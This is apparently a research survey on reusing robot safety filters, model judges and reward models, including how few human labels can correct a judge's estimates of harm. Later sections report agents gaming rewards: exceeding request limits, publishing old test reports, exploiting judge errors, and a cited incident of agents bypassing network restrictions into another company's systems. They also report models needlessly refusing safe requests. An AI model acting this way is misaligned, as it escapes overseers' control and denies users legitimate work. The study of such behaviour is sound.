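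The researchers replayed 30 recorded sweeps towards various forbidden regions with the filter switched on. Less than 2% of the time, the chocolates came closer than the threshold allowed. For comparison, they trained three ordinary latent safety filters, each for one region. None detected the danger when the forbidden region lay between two of the regions they were trained for.

AnySafe only handles pictures of outcomes that appeared in the world model's training data, and its similarity measure learned only about position. If an owner supplied a photograph of a scratched table with chocolates on it, the filter would probably respond to the position of the chocolates and not to the scratch.

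### Moving a filter to another robot

A filter for one robot may be wrong for another doing the same job. Two arms can move their grippers along the same path while their elbows swing in different directions, so that only one hits a vase. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter for several simulated two-armed robots. The filter represents each robot as a sequence of moving parts, each with a position, orientation and speed, so the same network can handle arms with different numbers of joints. It chooses a safe movement for each joint.

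The robots carried out five tasks, such as stacking bowls, with a drink carton in the way. The program that planned their movements ignored the carton. Tabbara and colleagues trained the filter on four robots and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each robot in turn. A program calculated the margin from the distance between the carton and the nearest part of the robot or of anything it held, so nobody had to label collisions. The table shows the percentage of episodes with a collision.

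| Robot | No filter | Filter trained with this robot | Filter trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Average | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |

On average, the filter made robots it had not trained on safer, but they still hit the carton in half of the episodes, and Piper hit it more often with the filter than without. The result for Franka-Panda is encouraging in one respect, because its arms have seven joints and the filter had trained only on arms with six. But ARX-X5 and UR5-WSG had fewer collisions with a filter that had never trained on them than with one that had, which is hard to explain except by chance. Each figure in the last column comes from a single trained filter, so the differences between robots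 aren't very reliable.

Training on several robots seemed to help. Filters trained on only one robot had an average collision rate of 54.4% on the other four, compared with 49.8% for those trained on four. The unfamiliar robots may have appeared in the earlier training data of the vision model that processes the camera images, which would make the test easier than it looks. Tabbara and colleagues did not test any harm that only a person could recognise. In principle, the label "broken vase" should be valid whichever robot broke the vase, and the difficulty is in predicting which movements would break it.

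### Warning the agent about danger

The safety representations of Mani and colleagues give an agent an estimate of how many steps it is from harm, but the agent still chooses its own actions. To train the model that makes this estimate, a program goes back through each finished episode and labels every state with the number of steps to the unsafe state. If the unsafe state came at step 40, the state at step 30 gets a label of 10. If the episode had no unsafe state, every state gets the largest possible label. The model then learns to predict a probability for each range of steps.

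In the experiments, the simulator reported the harm. If a person did this instead, marking one moment of harm would label all the states before it, saving effort much as marking the start of a spill does.

A latent safety filter's value function describes what would happen if the robot did its best to stay safe, while the estimated number of steps depends on what earlier agents actually did. Clumsy robots can therefore make a safe place look dangerous, as they did with the square beside the vase in RLSF. Mani and colleagues reduce this problem by learning from a variety of policies the agent has used, not only its latest one.

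A small grid world with water around an island shows why the warning can help. An agent that was only penalized for entering the water became so cautious that it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start. When the researchers added the distance to the nearest water to its observations, it explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal. The agent received the true distance, not a learned estimate.

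The final table compares how far the researchers tested reuse. Only the first three methods learned from human judgements of harm on their main tasks, and the harm in each of those tests was easy to see.

| Method | What it reuses | What still needs labels | How far transfer was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari classifier | The classifier that blocks actions | Each new game or type of catastrophe | Several other Pong agents, including one that sought catastrophes |
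| Latent safety filter | The value function and fallback policy | Each new type of failure | One human operator and two policies on the same arm; new bag colours worked, but stiffer bags did not |
| LatentCBF | The world model and margin function, and the value function for similar policies | Each new type of failure | One learned policy from three starting positions, and one scripted lift |
| AnySafe | One value function for many constraints | Object positions during set-up, then one picture per constraint | 30 sweeps towards different regions of one table |
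| CrossSafe | One filter for several robots | No human labels, but a program must measure the distance to obstacles | Five simulated robots, each left out of training once |
| Safety representations | The estimate of steps to harm | A cost signal for the new task | One simulated robot, from pressing buttons to reaching a goal |

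## When reused safety judgements fail, and how small human samples check them

A safety filter or learned cost function that worked for one robot can fail with the next one. The new robot may get into situations that the training data didn't contain, or it may learn to exploit the component's mistakes. The component may block so many actions that the robot never finishes its job. The job may require something that people had marked as harmful, such as picking up a vase. The component's own scores can look fine in all of these cases, so people have to check some of the new robot's behaviour. If a model judge has already rated thousands of episodes, a few hundred human checks can be enough to correct the average of its ratings.

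### When the world model predicts an impossible escape

A latent safety filter uses a world model to predict where each action leads. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that has to avoid two regions, one of which it never enters in the training recordings. The world model predicted that a car in that region would vanish and reappear somewhere safe. A filter trained on that prediction treats the region as harmless.

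Their filter, UNISafe, counts an unreliable prediction as a kind of failure. Next to the world model, the team trains five or ten small networks that also predict the next latent state, each from different random starting weights. The networks learn from the same recordings, so they agree about familiar movements and tend to disagree about movements they have never seen. Each prediction is a best guess with a spread around it, and the disagreement is

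u = H(average of all the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is an entropy, a number that grows as a prediction becomes more spread out. This extends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which SARL used to compare two policies, to any number of predictions. The subtraction separates ignorance from chance. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes for a wobbling tower, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If each network confidently predicts a different outcome, their average is much wider than any single prediction and u is large.

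The team sets the limit ε on disagreement by conformal prediction, using recordings held back from training. For a robot arm that played the block-stacking game Jenga, the team used 30 recordings. The program finds the level of disagreement that 90% of the steps in each recording stay below, then sets ε to the 28th smallest of the 30 levels. A new recording of the same kind then has at least a 90% chance of keeping at least 90% of its steps within the limit. This guarantee only limits false alarms about familiar situations, so the networks may still fail to disagree about an unfamiliar one.

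The margin function then becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ℓ(z) is the old margin, learned from human labels of visible failures, and κ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if a failure is visible or if the prediction is too uncertain. The safety Bellman equation works backwards from both, so the filter steers the robot away before it reaches a state where the world model can't be trusted.

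In one test with the car, the training data were 1,000 expert drives that stayed well clear of an obstacle and 50 random drives. An ordinary latent filter classed 30% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, with the car pointing at the obstacle, the ordinary fallback policy kept the car safe 63% of the time, compared with 82% for UNISafe's. Over all starting positions the two were about equal, at 98% and 97%. UNISafe's advantage in classifying states also disappeared with more training data, and with 500 random drives both filters had a balanced accuracy of 97%.

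The results were more striking in Jenga, where the arm had to pull a block out of a tower and place it on top. The team had 720 recordings, of which 90 ended in failure. They replayed 50 recordings in which the tower had collapsed, with a filter switched on. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter, but in only 8% with UNISafe, although the ordinary filter had a stricter safety threshold. UNISafe overrode 19% of the actions, while the ordinary filter overrode 8%. However, a replay repeats the same commands whatever the tower does, and all 50 recordings were dangerous, so this comparison doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a careful player. The team reports that a person controlling the arm could still make safe moves freely.

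UNISafe also stops the robot and calls for human help if even the fallback action leads to a prediction above the limit. In a demonstration, the robot continued when the target block had a new colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

Disagreement between the networks shows whether the system can predict a movement, but not whether people would mind the result. If the recordings contain many wine spills that nobody marked as failures, the networks' predictions for the next spill will agree, and the filter will allow it. Seo and colleagues also warn that a world model can be wrong about situations that count as familiar.

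### When optimisation finds the judge's mistakes

Errors in a learned judge do more damage when a policy searches for whatever the judge scores highest. A fallback policy picks the action with the highest predicted safety, so if the value function overrates an unfamiliar action, the policy is likely to choose that action.

Seo and colleagues observed this in a simulation where an arm had to remove the middle block from a stack of three. They tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

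| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| COMBO, a general penalty on unfamiliar actions | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| UNISafe, with disagreement that includes chance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The ordinary filter overestimated the safety of unfamiliar actions and proposed unsafe ones as replacements. The COMBO filter replaced more than half of the arm's actions, but the arm failed as often as it did without a filter. On the real Jenga tower, the ordinary filter kept choosing uncertain actions even after the team raised its threshold, because the inflated safety values also exceeded the new threshold.

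These experiments don't vary how hard the policy searches, so they can't show how quickly the problem grows, but a simple calculation gives an idea. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of harmful shortcuts, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries 10 of these shortcuts has about a 10% chance of finding one that the judge passes. With 100 the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is almost certain to find one. The agent then repeats that shortcut on every delivery, because the shortcut earns more reward and no penalty. A judge that was right about 99% of harmful shortcuts can therefore be wrong about nearly every episode of the trained agent. Only human labels on the trained agent's own episodes can reveal this.

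### When caution stops the work

One version of UNISafe in the table measured disagreement without separating ignorance from chance, so it treated any noisy movement as dangerous. A ranking by failure rate alone would put this version first, at 18%, but the difference from the standard version's 20% could easily be luck. It also left 28% of attempts unfinished and succeeded less often than the arm with no filter.

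The filter's accuracy depends as much on the threshold as on the measure. In another test with the car, the forbidden region never appeared in the training data. With the calibrated threshold, the filter rejected 7% of safe states and accepted 5% of unsafe ones. When the team lowered the threshold by 0.3, the filter rejected 15% of safe states and still accepted 4% of unsafe ones. When they raised it by 0.3, the filter accepted 57% of unsafe states.

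Overestimated costs in RLSF, like a strict threshold, can keep a robot from doing its job. Whoever checks a reused component therefore has to record whether the robot did its job as well as whether it caused harm.

### When the same action stops being harmful

A robot that has learned never to touch a vase cannot pack one. In the closest experiment to this case, the hazards move but what counts as harm stays the same. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, trained agents on one task in a small grid world and then adapted them to another. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross the ice without falling into a hole, and the holes are in different places in the second task. In Poisoned Apple, the safe and poisoned apples swap places.

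SafeAdapt is a method for learning a second task without forgetting what was unsafe in the first. In Frozen Lake, agents that kept their first policy never reached the second task's goal. Agents retrained in the ordinary way reached it, but forgot how to avoid the old holes.

The program starts from a function that marks an action as unsafe if it has any chance of reaching an unsafe state at the next step. It lists every state that has at least one unsafe action. It then searches for the largest box around the trained policy's parameters in which every policy prefers a safe action in every listed state. The box lets each parameter move up or down by a certain amount.

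To prove this, the program adds up the probabilities that a policy gives to the safe actions. With M safe actions in a state, the sum has to exceed M/(M + 1). For two safe actions, that is 2/3. At least one of them then has a probability above 1/3, while all the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3, so the most probable action is safe. The program calculates a single lower bound on the sum that holds for the whole box. The agent then trains on the new task with PPO, and after each update the program moves any parameter that has left the box back to its edge.

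The table shows averages over ten random seeds. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is an older method that penalises changes to parameters important for the first task.

| Environment | Method | Old task: listed states with a safe choice | Old task: safe episodes | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
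| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | Ordinary retraining | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

This is a clear success in Frozen Lake. In Poisoned Apple, every method already had a perfect safety record in the episodes the agents played, so the proof prevented no harm there. SafeAdapt's agent also earned less than half of the original agent's 1.96 on the old task. It still avoided the poisoned apples but was much worse at collecting the good ones.

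The proof covers only safety on the old task, so the adapted agent may fall into a new hole. The box may not contain any policy that can do the new task, or even the old one. The proof also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action, so an agent that is still exploring can take an unsafe one.

Every listed state must have at least one safe action, which rules out states in which a vase is already tipping over. The states must also be few enough for a program to list them all. A person labelling by hand would have to provide about 40,000 labels for a room of 100 squares with four possible moves and a vase that could stand on any square.

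After a change of meaning, SafeAdapt still needs a person to decide whether the old judgement holds. If the robot's input is the same in both tasks and the new task requires an action that the old labels forbid, no policy in the box will take that action. If the input states which task the robot is doing, as in Frozen Lake, the two tasks have different states, and the proof doesn't apply to the new ones.

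### Correcting a judge with 200 labels

Suppose a model judge has rated 10,000 episodes of a new agent and flagged 32% of them as harmful. The judge makes mistakes, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to correct such an average with a small set of trusted labels. The estimate is

judge's mean over the N unlabelled episodes + mean of (human − judge) over the n labelled episodes

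where a harmful episode counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0. People check another 200 episodes, drawn at random from the same source, and the judge rates these too. They find three harmful episodes that the judge missed and seven false alarms. A miss gives a difference of +1 and a false alarm gives −1, so the mean difference is (3 − 7)/200, or −2 percentage points. The estimate is 30%.

Its standard error is

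√( σ²_d / n + σ²_f / N )

where σ²_d is the variance of the differences and σ²_f is the variance of the judge's ratings. Here σ²_d is 10/200 − 0.02², or 0.0496, and σ²_f is 0.32 × 0.68, or 0.2176. The result is about 1.6 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone would also give 30%, but with a standard error of √(0.21/200), or 3.2 points. Reaching 1.6 points without the judge would take about 780 labels.

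The gain comes from the human and the judge agreeing on 190 of the 200 episodes. People only have to measure the disagreement, which varies much less than the harm itself.

Using the judge alone would be a mistake, because its 95% interval, 31.1% to 32.9%, is narrow but excludes 30%. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measured this problem in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, using human ratings of machine translations. They repeatedly drew samples with 20 to 200 human labels and 800 ratings from an automatic metric. Intervals based only on a language-model metric contained the true difference between two translation systems about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human labels alone. All of their data came from translation, and they didn't model disagreement between annotators.

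An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the judge's error rates. In the example, the judge correctly labels 57 of the 60 harmful episodes and 133 of the 140 harmless ones, which is 95% of each group. The corrected share is (0.32 − 0.05)/0.90, which is again 30%, but the standard error is about 1.8 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples the prediction-powered estimate always has the smaller variance.

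### Why the saving shrinks when harm is rare

Suppose the judge flags only 8% of the episodes, while the 200 checks again find three misses and seven false alarms. The estimate is then 6%, and its standard error is still about 1.6 points because it depends mostly on the ten disagreements. But when harm is rarer, the standard error from human labels alone is also lower, here 1.7 points. Using the judge with the 200 human labels is therefore only about as precise as using 220 human labels alone.

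If the judge flags 4% and makes the same ten errors, using it with the 200 labels gives an estimate only as precise as 78 labels would give alone. The team would therefore get a better estimate by ignoring the judge.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this last problem with a weight w:

human mean + w × (judge's mean on the unlabelled episodes − judge's mean on the labelled ones)

With w = 1 this is the original estimate, and with w = 0 it uses only the human labels. The program chooses the w that minimizes the estimate's variance. Chen and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, this version is as precise as the best estimator they derive from efficiency theory.

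| Flagged by the judge | Estimated harm | Standard error, labels alone | Standard error, w = 1 | What 200 labels are worth, w = 1 | What they are worth with the best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 30% | 3.2 points | 1.6 points | 780 | 860 |
| 8% | 6% | 1.7 points | 1.6 points | 220 | 320 |
| 4% | 2% | 1.0 points | 1.6 points | 78 | 205 |

According to Gao and colleagues, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between human and judge when there are far more unlabelled than labelled examples. In the three rows of the table, that is 78%, 39% and 2%. The best weight prevents the loss in the 2% row, but it saves almost no human labels there.

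The saving therefore shrinks for rare harms unless the judge's errors become rarer too. This also happens when the judge's error rates, rather than its number of misses, stay fixed. If w is 1, a judge that is right about 95% of harmful and 95% of harmless episodes makes 200 labels worth about 230 when 6% of episodes are harmful. When 2% are, the same labels are worth about 80, because false alarms about harmless episodes then outnumber the harmful episodes.

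The method works poorly for very rare harms. If an agent does harm in 0.1% of episodes, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no harmful episodes, in which case people can't find out how many the judge misses. The 3/n rule then applies, and the team needs thousands of human checks.

Small samples cause problems even when harm is common. *PPI++* claims that its intervals always improve on those from the labels alone, but w has to be estimated from the same few labels. Gao and colleagues found that the standard test could raise too many false alarms when there were few labels, and that a permutation test, which shuffles the data instead of assuming a normal distribution, was more reliable but less sensitive. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the corrected estimate can be worse than the classical one with very few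 labels, and its software doesn't report a result with fewer than 15. I'd treat 15 as a minimum rather than a target.

The labels must also be independent of the judge. If the 200 human answers were used to train the judge, it will agree with them unusually often and seem more accurate than it is. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic, 2023) describes a way to use one small set of labels for both training and correction, and reports that this is consistently more powerful than setting aside part of the labels for training.

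### Old corrections and new agents

A correction for a judge's errors that was measured on one agent can be wrong for later agents. Suppose a second robot does harm in 40% of its episodes, but its arm often hides the damage from the camera. The judge still clears 95% of the harmless episodes but catches only 70% of the harmful ones, so it flags 31% of all episodes. Subtracting 2 points, the correction measured on the first robot, gives 29%. The second robot then looks slightly safer than the first, which is at 30%, even though it is much worse.

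*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal like this in real data. Two language models answered exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and other models judged whether the answers were correct. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as J, the share of correct answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

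On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for the first model's answers and 0.09 for the second's. On mathematics questions the gap was smaller, 0.52 against 0.40, and could have been due to chance. On the biology questions, a comparison that used the same correction for both models confidently favoured the wrong one. In Fiedler's analysis, the bias from a shared Rogan–Gladen correction grows in proportion to 1/J, so a poor judge magnifies even a small difference between agents.

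Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a correction between them. This requires new labels for every model, which offsets part of the saving. Finding no clear difference in J between models doesn't prove that the correction carries over, since a small sample may be too noisy to show a difference.

### When to ask people again

These results suggest that a team can keep its old safety component when the task, environment or agent changes, but should treat the component's error rates as unknown until people have labelled a random sample of new episodes. None of the studies tests this rule as a whole.

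| What changed | What to ask before the first run | What to label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Does the new job require anything that the component blocks or penalises? | 200 random episodes of the new task |
| Environment | Could anything here go wrong that nobody has marked as harm before? | 200 random episodes, and separately any in which the filter halted |
| Agent, including one that has trained further against the judge | Nothing new, if the task and environment are the same | 200 random episodes from the finished agent |

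The questions in the middle column come first because more episodes can't correct a label whose meaning has changed. Episodes that the filter halted help find new dangers, but they have to stay out of the average because they aren't a random sample.

The team should decide in advance how much harm is acceptable and how often the robot must finish its job. It then calculates a 95% interval for the harm from the new labels and the judge's new ratings, without the old correction. If the whole interval is below the limit and the robot finishes its job often enough, the component can stay in use. If the whole interval is above the limit, the team retrains the component or goes back to human oversight. If the limit falls inside the interval, people label more episodes.

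For the robot whose arm hides the damage, people checking 200 episodes would find about 24 misses and 6 false alarms. The new correction is +9 points, which brings the estimate to 40%, with an interval from about 35% to 45%. The checks take 100 minutes at 30 seconds per episode. If the limit were 0.1% instead, people would have to judge about 3,000 episodes of the new robot without finding any harm, which would take 25 hours after every change.

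## Fewer human labels in language-model training

A language model can do harm through its words, for example by explaining how to break into a neighbour's wifi. A program can't check for this as easily as it can check whether a box has moved, so developers rely on people's judgements, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. An algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

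The reward model reduces the need for human labels because it scores answers that nobody has read. Even so, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual requirement at tens of thousands of human labels or more. Three methods from 2022 to 2024 laid the groundwork for training models with less human effort, or at least with better-organised effort.

### A separate cost for harmful answers

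Annotators who are asked only which of two answers is better must weigh helpfulness against harm. If the request is for murder advice, for example, the more complete answer is also the more dangerous one. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) separated the two judgements, much as a constrained MDP separates reward from cost. Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers by helpfulness and, independently, by harmlessness. Two annotators agreed on 69% of the helpfulness rankings and 67% of the safety rankings, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

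The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The safety labels train a cost model, which gives each answer a number C. For a pair of answers, the loss is

−ln σ( C_worse − C_better ) − ln σ( s_worse · C_worse ) − ln σ( s_better · C_better )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), "worse" means more harmful, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term only affects the order of the answers, so adding 10 to every cost would leave it unchanged. The other two terms push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. This gives a limit on the cost a definite meaning, which Li and colleagues found was missing from costs learned from rankings alone.

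PPO then trains the language model on (R − λC)/(1 + λ), where R is the helpfulness score, C is the cost, and λ is the adjustable multiplier of Lagrangian relaxation. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost. Safe answers have negative costs, so enough of them can offset a very harmful one. The team tightened the limit to −3 in the second and third rounds of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which builds on this method, criticizes it for not formally guaranteeing that the trained model will meet the constraint.

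Crowdworkers judged 53% of the original model's answers to a set of test prompts harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's answers after three rounds of training. They also found the final model more helpful. For comparison, the team tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, and none improved both helpfulness and harmlessness as much, according to GPT-4's evaluations.

*Safe RLHF* makes human labels more useful but doesn't reduce their number. The team's contractor selected 70 annotators from about 200 candidates. Each prompt had three to six answers, which gives 3 to 15 pairs. The researchers rechecked at least a tenth of every batch.

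There is little evidence that the cost model can be reused. Dai and colleagues collected new labels and trained a new cost model in every round, because the language model's answers had changed. The first cost model told safe answers from unsafe ones with 96% accuracy, but the next two were only about 85% accurate, perhaps because the remaining harm was subtler. Dai and colleagues didn't test whether a cost model trained on one language model's answers works for a different language model.

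### Written principles in place of harm labels

*Constitutional AI* trains a language model without any human harm labels. People write a short list of principles, and a language model applies them. One of the 16 principles for comparing answers is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

The process starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which answers a prompt designed to provoke harm. A program instructs the model to criticise its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it, and repeats this step until there are four rewritten versions. A fresh model then learns from the rewritten answers. It produces two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model compares them using another random principle. The program records the probability that the feedback model assigns to each answer, such as 0.8 and 0.2, so a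 close call has less influence than a clear one. A preference model learns from these probabilities together with human comparisons of helpfulness, and the rest of the training is ordinary RLHF.

The feedback model made 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness. A person would have needed about 2,800 hours to make them, at the average of 56 seconds each that He and colleagues measured for such comparisons. People still made 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness and wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts. Testing 24 versions of the models took another 18,409 human comparisons.

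Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human harm labels. The comparison put the human-trained model at a somewhat unfair disadvantage, because the workers' instructions had changed. The workers who supplied its labels compared answers only by harm and often rewarded evasive replies, whereas those in the final test were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

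That mismatch is also a good argument for written principles. When a team changes its mind about evasiveness, its old human labels are out of date, but it can reword a principle and rerun the comparisons. Written principles also carry over easily to new prompts, although someone still has to check that the feedback model applies them sensibly. Bai and colleagues found that too much training over-optimised the model, which then gave harsh replies and used stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They also warn that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people haven't properly observed.

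### Short rules and 518 labelled answers

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the model to work out what harm is. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced such principles with narrow statements that are either true or false. Examples are that an answer contains a short apology, that it criticises the user, or that it complies with the request. A grader model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and rules specify which combinations are ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each type of request. The total reward is

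R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

To find the weights w, the team had a model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that deserves a refusal, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed ones, and an answer with the forbidden content. For each pair, with a the better answer and b the worse one, a program minimises

max( 0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a) )

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. If the helpfulness model gives the forbidden answer 2.5 and the refusal 2.0, the rules have to favour the refusal by at least 1.5.

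The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and used them to improve the grader's instructions. This number slightly understates the work, because each answer needed a verdict on every statement. That took roughly 7,600 quick yes-or-no decisions if they judged only the statements relevant to each type of request. For the comparison model, annotators rated about 27,000 answers, four for each of the 6,700 prompts, on a detailed scale from 1 to 7.

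Members of the team then judged the trained models' answers without knowing which model had written them.

| What the model trained on | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into one score, 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human labels. But this score counts a needless refusal and forbidden content as equally bad, and even the model with no safety training scores higher than the one with human labels. If harmful answers matter much more than needless refusals, the human labels gave the better result.

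Human labels were also harder to correct. The first model trained on them refused every safe request in the test, because too few examples showed annotators marking down needless refusals. The safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data, and the team noticed the shortage only after a full training run. With the rules, a program penalises a needless refusal as soon as the model produces one.

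The same rules worked with other reward models without new labels. They reduced needless refusals by 16% when added to a reward model that had made its language model overcautious, and by 10% when added to one trained on outdated safety data. The weights must be refitted for each reward model, but this takes only a couple of minutes on a laptop. But the grader has to be a capable model. The largest version judged 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest only 44%, which is worse than guessing.

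| Method | What people still do | Human labels of harm in training | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | Mark and rank answers in every round | All of them, from 70 annotators | The cost model in principle, though the team trained a new one each round |
| *Constitutional AI* | Write principles and prompts, compare answers for helpfulness, test the result | None | The principles, for any new prompt |
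| Rule-based rewards | Write the policy and the statements, label examples for the grader | 518 answers | The rules and the grader, with new weights for each reward model |

With each step down the table, people spend less effort judging answers and more specifying in advance what makes an answer harmful, though they still label a small set of answers to check the grader. This suits refusals, which are easy to describe. Mu and colleagues expect the approach to be harder to apply where quality is subjective.

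### Agents that break rules because it pays

All three methods score what a model writes. An agent with tools can also delete files, change settings or get into systems that nobody asked it to touch, and its final message may not mention any of this. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) cites an incident in which agents at OpenAI bypassed network restrictions and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while looking for solutions to their tasks.

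Shen studied this problem in simulated workplaces where breaking a stated rule earns more reward than following it. In one task, the agent completes jobs using an outside service and may make only a limited number of requests. The tools don't enforce the limit, so if it is 10 and the agent has already made 8 requests, a batch of 4 more still goes through, and the program records a violation. Switching to another account or getting a refund doesn't erase the violation. In another task, the agent repairs software and must publish a test report for the current version, but the tools also let it publish an old report or change the tests.

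Before training, a program screens each task by running two solutions: one that follows the rules, to prove that the task can be done honestly, and one that breaks them and earns more reward than any honest solution could. A violation during training counts as "certified profitable" if the agent's reward exceeds the best honest reward, or an upper limit on it. In these cases the agent gained by breaking the rules, while other violations may just be clumsiness.

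The agents were copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model. One copy trained on the task reward alone. Another trained on the same reward, minus 1 point for any episode with a violation. No person judged any episode, because all the human judgement went into the rules.

The table shows the results of 48 attempts per agent at new tasks with a limited allowance of requests. The last row shows results for the same tasks with a larger allowance. Work is measured on a scale where 1 means the agent did everything.

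| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with any violation | 27% | 75% | 8% |
| Attempts with a certified profitable violation | 13% | 71% | 0% |
| Work done, small allowance | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Work done, larger allowance | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The agent trained on task reward did more real work but broke the rules far more often. A team that measured only its output would have seen steady progress. The agent trained with the penalty used the extra requests when it had permission (last row), so it had not simply learned to avoid the service.

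The timing of the penalty also mattered. When Shen introduced it only after an agent had learned to break the rules, the agent still broke them in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 of 48 for an agent that continued training without the penalty.

### How far the caution carried over

The more important test for reuse is whether an agent that learned to follow rules in one kind of task also follows them in another. Shen trained agents only on software repair and tested them on spending a budget over several periods. Each agent made 62 attempts with a restricted budget. The agent trained on task reward alone committed certified profitable violations in 45.2% of them, compared with 27.4% for the agent trained with the penalty.

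That fall looks less impressive given that the model committed certified profitable violations in 32.3% of attempts before any training. The difference between 32.3% and 27.4% is three attempts out of 62 and could easily be chance. When all violations are counted, the untrained agent and the agent trained with the penalty each committed them in 39 of 62 attempts, while the agent trained on task reward alone did so in 46. The penalty seems to have stopped training from making the agent less safe on an unfamiliar task, but it didn't make the agent much safer than it was at the start.

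Transfer in another direction was stronger. Agents that had trained on requests and budgets had to release a product while its owner changed the rules for test reports and approvals. They completed the work without a violation in this share of 64 attempts:

| Task | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing rules for reports and approvals | 67% | 53% | 89% |
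| The same, with permissions that the owner withdraws and restores | 42% | 45% | 56% |

In the first row, the penalty clearly improved on the original model. In the second row, the agent with the penalty still broke a rule in 28 of 64 attempts, even though all the agents finished the work.

Shen compared one trained agent of each type in each test, so it's unclear how much the results would vary with other random training seeds. The tasks also state every rule, and a program can detect every breach. A household or office has many unwritten expectations, and for those a developer needs a judge who can recognise harm without an exact test.

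### How often model judges agree with people

Several groups have recently tested whether a language model can make safety judgements in place of people. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a 2025 study of agents that change as they gain experience, Gemini 2.5 Pro and doctoral students with expertise in safety rated the same cases. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with human annotators on requests that involve images. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people and a model scored the risk of an agent's tool calls from 0 (likely severe risk) to 3 (certainly no risk). *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two model judges with three people on how harmful models' reasoning and answers were, but did not cover their actions.

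| What they judged | Source | Size of the comparison | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of responses about images | *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* | 100 responses | 97% |
| Agents that exploit flaws in their reward | *Your Agent May Misevolve* | 40 cases per model | At least 95% for each model |
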